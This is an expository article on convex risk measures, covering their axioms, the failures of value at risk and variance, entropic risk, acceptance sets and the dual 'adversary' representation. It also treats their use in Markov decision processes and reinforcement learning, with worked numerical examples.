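# Convex risk measures in decision-making, control and reinforcement learning

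## Random payoffs, risk and sequential decisions

A risk measure assigns a single number to an uncertain payoff, so that a decision-maker can rank the available choices. A convex risk measure satisfies three axioms: a better payoff never has a higher risk, adding a sure gain lowers the risk by exactly that amount, and diversifying never raises the risk. The theory comes from finance, where banks and their regulators wanted to know how much capital to hold against a position. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace it to a 1999 paper by Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, follows its spread into engineering design, statistics and machine learning.

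### A sure 2 or a gamble

Suppose an agent has to choose once between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.5, nothing with probability 0.4, and −20 with probability 0.1. The gamble's expectation, or mean, is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) = 3. Since 3 is more than 2, the agent should gamble if it goes by the mean.

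That is good advice for an agent who makes this choice a thousand times, provided it can absorb the losses along the way. The thousand gambles bring in 3000 on average. Each has a standard deviation of 9, so if the outcomes are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 285 and will very rarely fall below the 2000 that the sure option guarantees. But this agent chooses only once. Half the time it gets 0 or −20 and would have done better to take the 2. One time in ten it loses 20, and if it owns only 15, it has no later round in which to win the money back.

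Royset argues that the mean is a sensible guide when people make the same decision repeatedly, care about average performance and have good reason to trust the probabilities. A Mars landing happens only once. A driverless car makes its decisions many times, but a good average does not make a few terrible drives acceptable. The probabilities may also be wrong. If the true probability of −20 in the gamble above is 0.15 rather than 0.1, and that of 0 is 0.35, the mean drops from 3 to 2 and the gamble loses its whole advantage.

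*Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) compares a sure 10 with a gamble that has the same mean, a one-in-five chance of 50. A risk-averse agent may take the sure 10, a risk-seeking agent may take the gamble, and a risk-neutral agent, who looks only at the mean, is indifferent between them. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer one of these attitudes to risk over another, so the gamble is not the wrong choice.

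### Certainty equivalents and risk measures

Föllmer and Weber define a random payoff X as a function that assigns to each possible scenario the amount the agent ends up with in that scenario. The probability distribution of X gives its possible values and how likely they are. The payoff contains more information than its distribution, and this matters for diversification. For example, a bet that pays 1 if a coin lands heads and a bet that pays 1 if the same coin lands tails have the same distribution, but an agent who holds both gets 1 for sure, while an agent who holds the heads bet twice gets 2 or nothing.

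One way of pricing a gamble goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Give the agent a utility function u that rises with wealth, but ever more slowly, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Then find the sure amount that has the same utility as the gamble has on average. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, write as the inverse of u applied to E[u(X)]. Bernoulli took the logarithm of total wealth for u. With that choice, an agent who owns 30 values the gamble above at

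exp(0.5 log 40 + 0.4 log 30 + 0.1 log 10) − 30 ≈ 1.04,

and takes the sure 2. An agent who owns 100 values the same gamble at about 2.57 and plays.

A risk measure rho assigns each random payoff X a number rho(X), its risk, where lower is better. Föllmer and Weber interpret rho(X) as the smallest sure amount of capital that someone must add to X to make it acceptable, so risk has the same unit as the payoff. We normalize rho so that a payoff of zero has risk 0. Adding a sure gain to a payoff lowers its risk by the amount of the gain, so a sure payoff of m has risk −m. A sure payoff of −rho(X) therefore has the same risk as X and is called the certainty equivalent of X under rho. The agent prefers the gamble to a sure payoff of 2 exactly when the gamble's risk is below −2.

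Bernoulli's logarithmic utility does not fit this scheme because it makes the value of the gamble depend on the agent's wealth. A convex risk measure gives the gamble the same certainty equivalent however much sure money the agent already holds.

The risk-neutral risk measure, rho(X) = −E[X], gives the gamble a risk of −3, so the agent plays. The worst-case risk measure is the largest possible loss, here 20, so an agent who uses it would rather pay 19 for certain than play. Most measures in practical use give a value between these two.

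Sign conventions vary in this literature. From here on, X is always a payoff, which the agent wants large, and rho(X) is its risk, which the agent wants small. Royset works with costs, as control engineers usually do. He applies a risk measure R to a random cost C, and a sure cost of c has risk c. Setting X = −C and rho(X) = R(−X) converts his costs to payoffs and leaves the risk unchanged. One of Royset's examples has two decisions whose costs share the same mean, −1/3, and the same standard deviation, but the largest possible cost is 1 under one decision and 1/3 under the other. In payoff terms, both decisions have mean 1/3, their worst payoffs are −1 and −1/3, and their worst-case risks are still 1 and 1/3. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use another convention and maximise a quantity that equals −rho(X).

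### Markov decision processes

In many problems, an agent makes a sequence of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In a slightly simplified version of the definition in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), the chance that the next state is s'. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

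A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A randomised policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws a new action from it at every visit. Policies may also depend on the whole history, which requires memory. Grand-Clément points out that randomised policies are hard to explain to practitioners, for example in a hospital, because the decision depends partly on a random number generator.

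Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the usual way to add them up is to discount them. A reward that arrives t steps ahead counts gamma^t times its face value, where the discount factor gamma is at least 0 and strictly below 1, which keeps an endless sum finite. The total is

X = r(s_0, a_0) + gamma r(s_1, a_1) + gamma^2 r(s_2, a_2) + ...

This X is a random payoff in the same sense as the gamble, because chance decides which states the agent passes through. The value function of a policy gives, for each state s, the expectation of X when the agent starts in s and follows that policy. (Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, first defines it without discounting, over a finite number of steps.)

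Expectation has a property that makes the search for a good policy manageable. The mean of the total is the reward now plus the discounted mean of everything later, and the mean of everything later is an average, over the possible next states, of the mean from each of them. So the best achievable value V(s) satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + gamma × sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) V(s') }.

This is the risk-neutral Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who first formulated such problems in the 1950s. Each state contributes one equation and one unknown.

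Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution. The core of the proof is that if two guesses at V differ by at most d in any state, applying the right-hand side to each gives results that differ by at most gamma × d, because averaging and taking a maximum cannot enlarge the difference and gamma shrinks it. Applying the right-hand side leaves a solution unchanged, so the largest difference between two solutions must be 0. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess also gives a way to compute V, since each application multiplies the error by at most gamma.

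He also proves that a single deterministic policy achieves V in every state, and that no randomised or history-dependent policy does better. A randomised action earns an average of the numbers inside the braces, which cannot exceed the largest of them. This argument assumes risk neutrality and can fail under risk aversion.

### Two states, solved by hand

*Implementation Details*, a notebook for the QuantEcon software library, uses a small example from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs as a test case. In state 1 the agent can wait or grab. Waiting gives a reward of 5, and the agent then stays in state 1 or moves to state 2 with equal probability. Grabbing gives a reward of 10 and always moves the agent to state 2. State 2 has a single action, which gives a reward of −1 and keeps the agent there. The discount factor is 0.95.

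State 2 comes first, because nothing else affects it. V(2) = −1 + 0.95 V(2), so V(2) = −1/0.05 = −20. Grabbing in state 1 is then worth 10 + 0.95 × (−20) = −9. If the agent waits whenever it is in state 1, the value v of that state satisfies

v = 5 + 0.95 × (0.5 v + 0.5 × (−20)) = −4.5 + 0.475 v,

which gives v = −4.5/0.525 ≈ −8.57. That beats −9, so V(1) ≈ −8.57 and the optimal policy is to wait, even though grabbing pays twice as much on the spot. A randomised policy that tosses a fair coin between the two actions at every visit gets about −8.85, in between, as the averaging argument predicts.

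Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation gives the same answer more slowly. Starting from zero, the first three rounds give V(1) values of 10, 9.28 and 8.48, and with gamma at 0.95 it takes about 45 rounds to reduce an error to a tenth of its size. The best action also depends on the discount factor. The two actions tie at gamma = 10/11, about 0.91, and below that grabbing is better because the rewards from the long stay in state 2 are discounted too heavily.

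Grabbing always gives a total of −9. Under waiting, the total depends on how long the agent stays in state 1. With probability 1/2 it leaves after one period and gets −14, with probability 1/4 it leaves after two and gets −8.3, and with probability 1/8 it leaves after three and gets −2.9. The total is positive only if the agent lasts four periods or more, which also has probability 1/8. The choice resembles the earlier one between the sure 2 and the gamble. Waiting has the better mean, by 0.43, but an even chance of finishing 5 worse than grabbing, and the Bellman equation compares only the means.

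In the example, the agent knew every transition probability. Control means steering a system towards desired behaviour based on its observed state, usually with a model of the system. In reinforcement learning, the agent searches for a good policy by trial. It acts, observes the rewards and next states, and improves its policy without needing to know the transition probabilities in advance. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that both fields have roots in Bellman's method. A reward in reinforcement learning is a negative cost in control. Control engineers, however, have historically put stability ahead of optimality.

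### Three open choices

Replacing the mean with a risk measure requires answering three questions. The first is which risk measures are reasonable. The worst-case measure, under which the agent pays 19 to avoid the gamble, is a legitimate rule, but few people would want to follow it.

Mirzanejad and colleagues describe an agent who can pay for protection and then proceed cautiously, or skip the protection and proceed aggressively. They list the protected plan's total return as 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise, and the unprotected plan's as 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The unprotected plan has the higher mean, 26 against 18.7, but over the worst tenth of cases it averages −100, while the protected plan averages 7. An agent can apply its risk measure either once to the total return or anew at every step, and the two procedures can lead to different plans.

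An agent with a randomised policy creates part of the uncertainty itself, so one must decide whether the risk measure should apply to that part too. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) assumes that players are averse to the randomness of their opponents but not to their own. This assumption is common in the literature on risk-sensitive decisions, and there is also a mathematical reason for it. If players are averse to their own randomness as well, the game may not have an equilibrium, which is a set of policies from which no player would gain by deviating alone.

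## The three axioms and what each one rules out

The worst-case measure satisfies all three axioms of a convex risk measure. Value at risk and variance, which banks and investors have used for decades, do not. So the axioms don't screen out extreme caution. A risk measure rho is convex if, for all random payoffs X and Y,

- X ≥ Y in every scenario implies rho(X) ≤ rho(Y) (monotonicity);
- rho(X + m) = rho(X) − m for every sure amount m (cash invariance);
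- rho(tX + (1 − t)Y) ≤ t rho(X) + (1 − t) rho(Y) for every t between 0 and 1 (convexity).

Monotonicity compares payoffs scenario by scenario, so it doesn't settle a choice like the sure 2 against the gamble, where each option does better in some scenarios. In the second axiom, m can be negative, so taking 5 away from a payoff raises its risk by 5.

In the convexity axiom, t is the share of the stake that goes into X, and the rest goes into Y. The mixing takes place inside each scenario, as in a portfolio. For example, someone who holds half of a bet on heads and half of a bet on tails of the same coin gets 0.5 for sure. The axiom does not cover tossing a second coin to decide which of the two bets to take, which gives 1 or nothing.

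The usual normalisation, rho(0) = 0, loses no generality, because subtracting the constant rho(0) from a measure preserves all three axioms. The gamble pays at least −20 and at most 10, so by monotonicity its risk lies between −10 and 20 under every normalised measure that satisfies the first two axioms. Under the same two axioms, if two payoffs differ by at most d in every scenario, their risks differ by at most d, because X ≤ Y + d gives rho(X) ≥ rho(Y) − d, and the same holds with X and Y swapped. Averages have this property too, and the proof that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution relied on it.

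### Why doubling a payoff may more than double its risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, examined the margin rules of exchanges and US securities regulators, along with quantile-based methods such as value at risk, and argued for a stricter list of four properties. Two are monotonicity and cash invariance. The others are subadditivity, rho(X + Y) ≤ rho(X) + rho(Y), and positive homogeneity, rho(cX) = c rho(X) for every c ≥ 0. The paper calls a measure with all four "coherent". For a positively homogeneous measure, subadditivity and convexity are equivalent, so a coherent measure is a convex risk measure that is also positively homogeneous.

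Several researchers then dropped the scaling requirement, independently according to Föllmer and Weber: Heath in 2000, Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, and Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*. Föllmer and Schied's reason was liquidity. The owner of a hundred shares can sell them at the market price, but someone who must sell ten million pushes the price down, and so loses more than a hundred thousand times what the small owner loses.

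The entropic risk measure, (1/beta) log E[exp(−beta X)], fails to scale even when there is no market to move. Its parameter beta, above 0, sets the degree of risk aversion. With beta = 0.1 the gamble has risk

10 × log(0.5 e^(−1) + 0.4 + 0.1 e^2) ≈ 2.80,

so the agent turns it down. Doubling the gamble gives payoffs of 20, 0 and −40 and a risk of 17.80, more than six times as much, because the exponential puts so much weight on the −40. Halving it gives a risk of −0.25. The same agent therefore accepts the gamble at half size, and in fact at any size up to about 58% of the original. An agent with a coherent measure accepts it at every size or at none, which is hard to defend for someone with limited means.

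Convexity alone still requires risk to grow at least in proportion to the position. For c > 1, X is a mixture of cX, with weight 1/c, and the zero position, so a normalised convex measure (one with rho(0) = 0) satisfies rho(cX) ≥ c rho(X).

Föllmer and Weber give two more reasons for dropping the scaling requirement. First, an agent may be able to offset part of a position by trading, but only up to fixed limits. Those limits stay the same when the position doubles, so the risk left after hedging does not scale proportionally, even if the agent started from a coherent measure. Second, an agent may want to accept exactly those positions whose expected utility stays above a threshold. With a strictly concave utility, this rule gives a convex measure that is not coherent.

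*Convex and coherent risk measures* (Föllmer and Schied, 2008) points out that under a subadditive measure, a bank can give each trading desk its own risk limit and know that the total risk stays within the sum of the limits. The entropic measure loses this guarantee. If two desks both hold the gamble, each has a risk of 2.80, but the bank holds the doubled gamble, which has a risk of 17.80.

### Value at risk can punish diversification

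Value at risk at level 5% is the smallest amount of cash that, when added to a position, reduces the probability of a loss to 5% or less. Föllmer and Weber still described it as the industry standard in 2015. It is monotone and cash-invariant, and it scales with the size of the position.

A loan that loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing has a value at risk of 0 at the 5% level, because the probability of a loss is below 5%. If the lender instead splits the same money equally between two independent loans of this kind, at least one defaults with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, and a single default loses 50. With 50 of added capital, the lender falls short only if both loans default, which has probability 0.16%. The value at risk of the split is therefore 50, but convexity would require it to be at most 0, the average of the two loans' values at risk.

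A lender who must keep value at risk at zero therefore has to put everything into one loan, even though splitting cuts the probability of losing the full 100 from 4% to 0.16%. The size of the rare loss also has no effect on value at risk, so a loan that loses 10,000 with probability 4% still has a value at risk of 0.

How much this matters in practice depends on the payoffs. Föllmer and Weber note that if all payoffs are jointly normal, value at risk equals minus the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation, and is then convex at any level up to 50%. The example depends on defaults, whose losses are not normally distributed.

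### Variance counts good luck as risk

Monotonicity rules out variance, which portfolio theory has used as its measure of risk since Harry Markowitz's work in the 1950s. Suppose an agent gets a free ticket that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The ticket is at least as good as having nothing in both scenarios, so monotonicity requires its risk to be no higher than the risk of having nothing. But its variance is 25, while the variance of having nothing is 0.

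Subtracting the mean does not fix this. Under the mean-variance measure −E[X] + ½ Var(X), the ticket has risk −5 + 12.5 = 7.5, so the agent would pay up to 7.5 to get rid of a ticket that cannot lose money. If it could commit in advance to discarding part of the prize, it would minimize its risk by discarding 8 of the 10. Putting a smaller weight on the variance only raises the prize at which the risk becomes positive. With weight c, a ticket with prize b has risk −b/2 + cb²/4, which is positive when b exceeds 2/c.

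The mean-variance measure is convex and cash-invariant, so monotonicity is the only axiom that excludes it. Variance alone also fails cash invariance, because adding a sure sum leaves it unchanged. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, adds that variance weighs gains and losses alike. The mean-variance measure's violation of monotonicity disappears if all payoffs are jointly normal, as value at risk's violation does, because one such payoff can be at least as good as another in every scenario only if the two differ by a constant.

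### Sure money, wealth and interest

Cash invariance is the most criticized axiom because it makes the agent's choices independent of its wealth. The entropic agent with beta = 0.1 turns down the gamble whether it owns 30 or 30 million. Bernoulli's agent accepts the gamble once it is rich enough, which seems closer to how people behave.

*Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (2023) shows that a preference for full insurance at one level of wealth carries over to every other level, but its strength need not. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) studies agents who weigh scenarios by a capacity, a generalised probability that need not be additive, and who may use different capacities at different levels of payoff. In that model, adding a sure amount to the payoff raises the certainty equivalent by that amount only if the agent uses the same capacity at every level.

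An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom, and so ignores its wealth, only if it has constant absolute risk aversion. Its certainty equivalent is then minus the entropic risk (or the plain mean). Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) also defend this case in *Monotone Additive Statistics* on the practical ground that an analyst often cannot observe agents' wealth.

Cash invariance is easiest to defend for a regulator, who wants to know how much cash would cover a shortfall, since each unit of cash reduces the shortfall by one unit. It is harder to defend for a decision-maker whose wealth changes over time, because a fixed rho implies the same appetite for risk after a ruinous loss as before it.

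El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, attack the axiom from another side. A bank sets capital aside today, but the payoff arrives later. If everybody knows the interest rate, the bank can discount the payoff first and the axiom survives. If the rate is uncertain, nobody knows what a sure unit of money next year is worth today. They therefore replace the equality with cash subadditivity,

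rho(X + m) ≥ rho(X) − m for every m ≥ 0,

so that m units of later money lower today's requirement by at most m. For example, suppose that a unit at the end of the period is worth somewhere between 0.9 and 1 today, and that a cautious agent counts gains at 0.9 and losses at 1 but is otherwise risk-neutral. The gamble becomes 9, 0 or −20, with risk −2.5. One more sure unit at the end makes it 9.9, 0.9 or −19, with risk −3.41. The extra unit has lowered the risk by 0.91.

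Another of their examples is the price of insuring a firm against insolvency, which is the average loss, with gains counted as zero, discounted at the risk-free rate. With an interest rate of zero, the gamble has a risk of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Adding a sure 5 lowers the risk to 1.5. Adding 20 lowers it to 0, and further cash changes nothing. This measure is monotone and convex but not cash invariant.

El Karoui and Ravanelli had interest rates in mind, but their axiom also allows the effect of added cash to depend on wealth. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity* that −E[u(X)]/k satisfies the axiom for every increasing utility function u whose slope never exceeds k. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility meets this condition if wealth stays above some positive floor. However, the result is a rescaled utility, so it can't be interpreted as an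 amount of capital.

Weakening the cash axiom also changes what diversification means. A measure is quasi-convex if a mixture is never riskier than the worse of its two parts, so diversifying does no harm. With cash invariance, quasi-convexity implies convexity. Adding rho(X) in cash to X and rho(Y) in cash to Y gives both payoffs risk 0. By quasi-convexity, any mixture of the new payoffs has risk at most 0. By cash invariance, that risk equals rho(tX + (1 − t)Y) − t rho(X) − (1 − t) rho(Y), which gives the convexity inequality. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Measures*, show that the equivalence fails under a weaker cash axiom, where the principle of diversification amounts only to quasi-convexity. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (2026) calls convexity and cash invariance too restrictive in many applications.

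Cash invariance still has a strong reason to be kept in sequential problems, because it lets an agent separate the reward it is sure to get now from the risk of everything that comes later. The Bellman equation depends on this separation.

### Acceptance sets

The acceptance set of a risk measure contains every payoff whose risk is 0 or less and so needs no added capital. The set determines the measure. By cash invariance, X + m is in the set exactly when rho(X) − m ≤ 0, so the smallest m that makes X acceptable is rho(X).

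A risk measure can also be defined from a set of acceptable payoffs. The set must meet three conditions: anything at least as good as an acceptable payoff is acceptable, some sure amount is acceptable, and taking enough cash out of any payoff makes it unacceptable. Then rho(X) is the smallest amount of cash that makes X acceptable when added to it, and rho is monotone and cash-invariant. Hamel proves that these sets and measures match one to one, provided that each set contains X whenever it contains X plus every positive amount of cash.

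With two scenarios, heads and tails, every payoff is a point in the plane. Adding cash moves the point along the diagonal, and the risk is the amount of cash it takes to reach the edge of the set of acceptable payoffs. For the worst-case measure, this set is the quadrant where neither coordinate is negative. For a risk-neutral agent with a fair coin, it is the half-plane where the coordinates add up to at least 0. The entropic set lies between the two, and its curved edge touches the edge of the half-plane at the origin.

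A risk measure is convex exactly when its set of acceptable payoffs is convex. It scales in proportion to the size of the position exactly when that set is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. For value at risk, the set consists of the payoffs that lose money with probability at most 5%. It contains each of the two loans above but not the half-and-half portfolio, so it is not convex. The entropic set consists of the payoffs X with E[exp(−beta X)] ≤ 1. It contains the gamble at half size but not at full size, so it is not a cone. Solving E[exp(−beta(X + m))] = 1 for m gives the entropic risk, (1/beta) log E[exp(−beta X)].

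### Law invariance

None of the three axioms involves probabilities. A measure is law-invariant if two payoffs with the same probability distribution always have the same risk. Value at risk and the entropic measure are law-invariant, and so is the worst-case measure as long as every scenario has positive probability. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) states that people can estimate a risk measure from observed payoffs only if it is law-invariant, because the observations give information only about the distribution.

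Law invariance and convexity together imply risk aversion. The gamble can be split into ten equally likely scenarios, with a payoff of 10 in five of them, 0 in four and −20 in one. Shifting the payoffs round by one to nine scenarios gives nine more gambles with the same distribution and hence the same risk. The average of all ten gambles is 3 in every scenario. By convexity, the risk of that sure 3 is at most the average of the ten equal risks, so the risk of the original gamble is at least −3. An agent with a law-invariant convex measure therefore never values the gamble above its mean.

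A convex measure that is not law-invariant can break this bound. An agent who suspects that a supposedly fair coin favours tails might measure risk as the expected loss with probabilities 0.4 for heads and 0.6 for tails. This measure satisfies all three axioms. It gives the bet on heads a risk of −0.4 and the bet on tails a risk of −0.6, although both bets have the same distribution, with mean 0.5, under the official probabilities.

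## The dual representation: a worst case with a penalty

The agent who suspected a fair coin of favouring tails measured risk as an expected loss under its own probabilities. Every convex risk measure extends this idea to many probability distributions. It computes the expected loss E_Q[−X] under each distribution Q and subtracts a penalty D(Q) that depends only on Q. The risk of X is the largest of the resulting values.

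Suppose there are n scenarios, so that a payoff X is a list of n numbers, X_1 to X_n. Föllmer and Schied prove that rho is a convex risk measure if and only if there is a penalty D such that, for every payoff X,

rho(X) = sup over Q of { E_Q[−X] − D(Q) }.

Here Q ranges over all probability distributions on the scenarios, "sup" is the supremum, or least upper bound, and D(Q) is a real number or plus infinity. An infinite penalty rules Q out. D must be bounded below and finite for at least one Q, since otherwise the supremum would be infinite. The normalisation rho(0) = 0 means the infimum of D is 0. David Heath stated the same theorem independently.

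### From the formula to the axioms

For a fixed Q, E_Q[−X] − D(Q) cannot rise if X improves in some scenarios and worsens in none. Adding a sure gain of m to X lowers it by exactly m. For a mixture of two payoffs, it equals the weighted average of its values for the two payoffs, with the same weights.

Taking the supremum over Q preserves these properties. If X ≥ Y in every scenario, the value of X under each Q is no higher than the value of Y, so rho(X) ≤ rho(Y). Adding m to X lowers its value under every Q by m, so it lowers the supremum by m. The value of the mixture tX + (1 − t)Y under each Q is at most t rho(X) + (1 − t) rho(Y), because the values of X and Y under that Q are at most rho(X) and rho(Y). The supremum therefore obeys the same bound, which is the convexity axiom.

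### From the axioms to the formula

The converse needs a construction from convex analysis. Take any list of weights y = (y_1, ..., y_n), which may be negative and need not add up to 1, and write y·X for y_1 X_1 + ... + y_n X_n. The convex conjugate of rho is

rho*(y) = sup over X of { −y·X − rho(X) }.

The first two axioms make rho* infinite unless y is a probability distribution:

- Suppose some weight y_j is negative. Let X pay c > 0 in scenario j and nothing elsewhere. By monotonicity rho(X) ≤ 0, so the expression in braces is at least −c y_j, which grows without limit as c grows.
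- Suppose the weights add up to s, which is not 1. Let X be a sure payoff of m. By cash invariance rho(X) = −m, so the expression equals m(1 − s). A large positive m (if s < 1) or a large negative m (if s > 1) makes it as big as one likes.

It remains to recover rho from rho*. The definition of rho* gives rho(X) ≥ −y·X − rho*(y) for every X and y, so only equality is in question, and this is where convexity comes in. At any point X0, the graph of a finite convex function on n-dimensional space has a plane that touches it there and lies nowhere above it. In other words, there are weights y such that, for every X,

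rho(X) ≥ rho(X0) − y·(X − X0).

Rearranging gives −y·X − rho(X) ≤ −y·X0 − rho(X0). The supremum that defines rho*(y) is therefore reached at X = X0, so rho*(y) = −y·X0 − rho(X0). This is finite, so y is a probability distribution, which we call Q. Hence rho(X0) = E_Q[−X0] − rho*(Q), which is the formula with D = rho*. With finitely many scenarios, some Q always reaches the supremum over Q in the formula, so it is a maximum.

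Hamel derives the formula from the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, which gives the conditions under which a convex function equals the conjugate of its conjugate. Föllmer and Schied instead use the set of acceptable payoffs, which is convex. If a payoff lies outside this set, a plane separates it from the set, and the direction of the plane determines Q.

The mean-variance measure is convex and cash-invariant but not monotone, so its weights add up to 1 but can be negative. For the free ticket that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, the touching plane has weight −2 on heads and 3 on tails. The "expected loss" under these weights is 20 and the penalty is 12.5, so the agent would pay 7.5 to get rid of the ticket. No probability distribution could give a positive expected loss here, because the ticket never loses money.

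### The smallest penalty

One risk measure can have several penalties. With two scenarios, heads and tails, the worst-case measure is the larger of the two losses. A penalty of 0 for every distribution Q produces this measure. So does a penalty that is 0 when Q makes either heads or tails certain and infinite otherwise, because an average of the two losses never exceeds the larger one.

Among all the penalties that produce a given rho, there is a smallest, and it is the conjugate from the proof:

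D_min(Q) = sup over all X of { E_Q[−X] − rho(X) } = sup over acceptable X of E_Q[−X].

Any penalty D that represents rho must satisfy D(Q) ≥ E_Q[−X] − rho(X) for every X, so it cannot be below D_min. The two suprema agree because X + rho(X) is acceptable and has expected loss E_Q[−X] − rho(X) under Q. From here on, D means the smallest penalty, D_min.

By the second supremum, D(Q) is the largest expected loss under Q of any payoff that the agent accepts without extra capital. In *Convex Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Knispel compare the distributions Q to stress tests. A payoff is acceptable exactly when its expected loss under each Q is at most D(Q). Otherwise, its risk is the largest amount by which its expected loss under any Q exceeds D(Q).

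The reference distribution P often has a penalty of 0. An agent with a law-invariant convex measure never values a payoff above its mean, so E_P[−X] ≤ rho(X) for every X and D(P) = 0. Without law invariance, P can have an infinite penalty, which rules it out. For example, the agent who evaluates the coin bets with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 has a penalty of 0 for that distribution and infinity for every other, including P, the fair coin.

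### Coherent measures and fixed sets of distributions

Under a coherent measure, every positive multiple of an acceptable payoff is acceptable. Suppose that, under some Q, an acceptable X has a positive expected loss. Then cX is also acceptable for every c > 0, with c times the expected loss, so D(Q) is infinite. If no acceptable payoff has a positive expected loss under Q, then D(Q) = 0, since the zero payoff is acceptable and has expected loss 0. No other values are possible, and the formula reduces to

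rho(X) = sup over Q in a fixed set of E_Q[−X].

The set contains every distribution for the worst-case measure and only P for the risk-neutral measure. An agent between these extremes might evaluate the gamble on 10, 0 or −20 by allowing the probability of −20 to be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, with the probability of 0 making up the difference. The gamble's mean is lowest at 0.15, where it is 2, so its risk is −2. Doubling the gamble doesn't change the worst distribution, so the risk doubles to −4.

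Artzner and his co-authors proved this version for finance. According to Föllmer and Knispel, the statistician Peter Huber had already stated it under the name "upper expectations", with a proof for finitely many scenarios.

### An adversary who pays to shift probabilities

The formula describes a game between an agent and an adversary. The agent chooses a payoff, and the adversary, who sees the choice, replaces P with a distribution Q that is worse for the agent. The adversary receives the expected loss under Q minus the penalty D(Q), and the risk of the payoff is the most the adversary can receive. In the coherent case, the penalty is zero for some distributions and infinite for the rest. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) uses "soft" for penalties that discourage large changes without forbidding them. Robust MDPs extend the game to sequential decisions,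 with an adversary who chooses the transition probabilities.

For the entropic measure, the price is proportional to the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, which is the sum over scenarios of q log(q/p), with q and p the probabilities under Q and P. It is 0 when Q = P and positive otherwise. The penalty is

D(Q) = (1/beta) × relative entropy of Q with respect to P.

With beta = 0.1, the adversary pays 10 per unit of relative entropy. Here are some of its options against the gamble:

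| Probabilities of 10, 0 and −20 | Expected loss | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 (the reference P) | −3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 7.50 | 5.14 | 2.36 |
| 0.139, 0.302, 0.559 | 9.78 | 6.98 | 2.80 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 17.50 | 17.58 | −0.08 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 20.00 | 23.03 | −3.03 |

The adversary does best by raising the probability of −20 from 0.1 to 0.559. Raising it further increases the expected loss, but increases the penalty by more. Making −20 certain would leave the adversary slightly worse off than not changing the probabilities at all.

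The best Q comes from multiplying each reference probability by exp(−beta X) and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. For the gamble, the products are 0.5 e^(−1) ≈ 0.184, 0.4 and 0.1 e^2 ≈ 0.739. They add up to 1.323, and dividing by this total gives 0.139, 0.302 and 0.559. To see why no other choice does better, call this distribution Q*. Substituting its definition into the relative entropy gives, for every Q,

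E_Q[−X] − D(Q) = (1/beta) log E_P[exp(−beta X)] − (1/beta) × relative entropy of Q with respect to Q*.

The last term is 0 when Q = Q* and lowers the total for every other Q. The maximum is therefore the entropic risk of 2.80, and only Q* reaches it.

A smaller beta penalizes the adversary's changes more heavily. At beta = 0.01, the penalty is 100 per unit of relative entropy, so the adversary raises the probability of −20 only to 0.125, and the risk is −2.58, close to the risk-neutral value of −3.

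The game also explains why the entropic risk grows faster than the stake. If the agent doubles the gamble, the adversary's prices stay the same but every change of probability brings in twice as much. It now raises the probability of −20 (which has become −40) to 0.921, collects an expected loss of 36.62 and pays 18.82, which leaves the risk of 17.80 found earlier. In general, the risk per unit of a position of size c is

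rho(cX)/c = sup over Q of { E_Q[−X] − D(Q)/c },

so a larger position has the same effect as a lower price. Barrieu and El Karoui (2007), in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives via Minimization of Risk Measures*, show that, as c grows, the risk per unit approaches the worst expected loss over all Q with a finite penalty. For the entropic measure and this gamble, that limit is the full 20.

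The adversary need not represent anything the agent believes. An agent who trusts P completely and has an exponential utility function gets the same 2.80, so the formula alone does not show whether Q represents doubt about P.

### The worst-case distribution as a derivative

The adversary's best Q also measures how much each scenario matters. If exactly one Q reaches the maximum at X, then

the derivative of rho(X) with respect to X_i is −q_i,

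where q_i is the probability of scenario i under that Q, so the derivatives add up to −1 and none of them is positive. For the gamble, an agent with beta = 0.1 gains about 0.559 in certainty equivalent for each unit by which the −20 improves, and only 0.139 for each unit added to the 10. A risk-neutral agent would value these improvements at 0.1 and 0.5.

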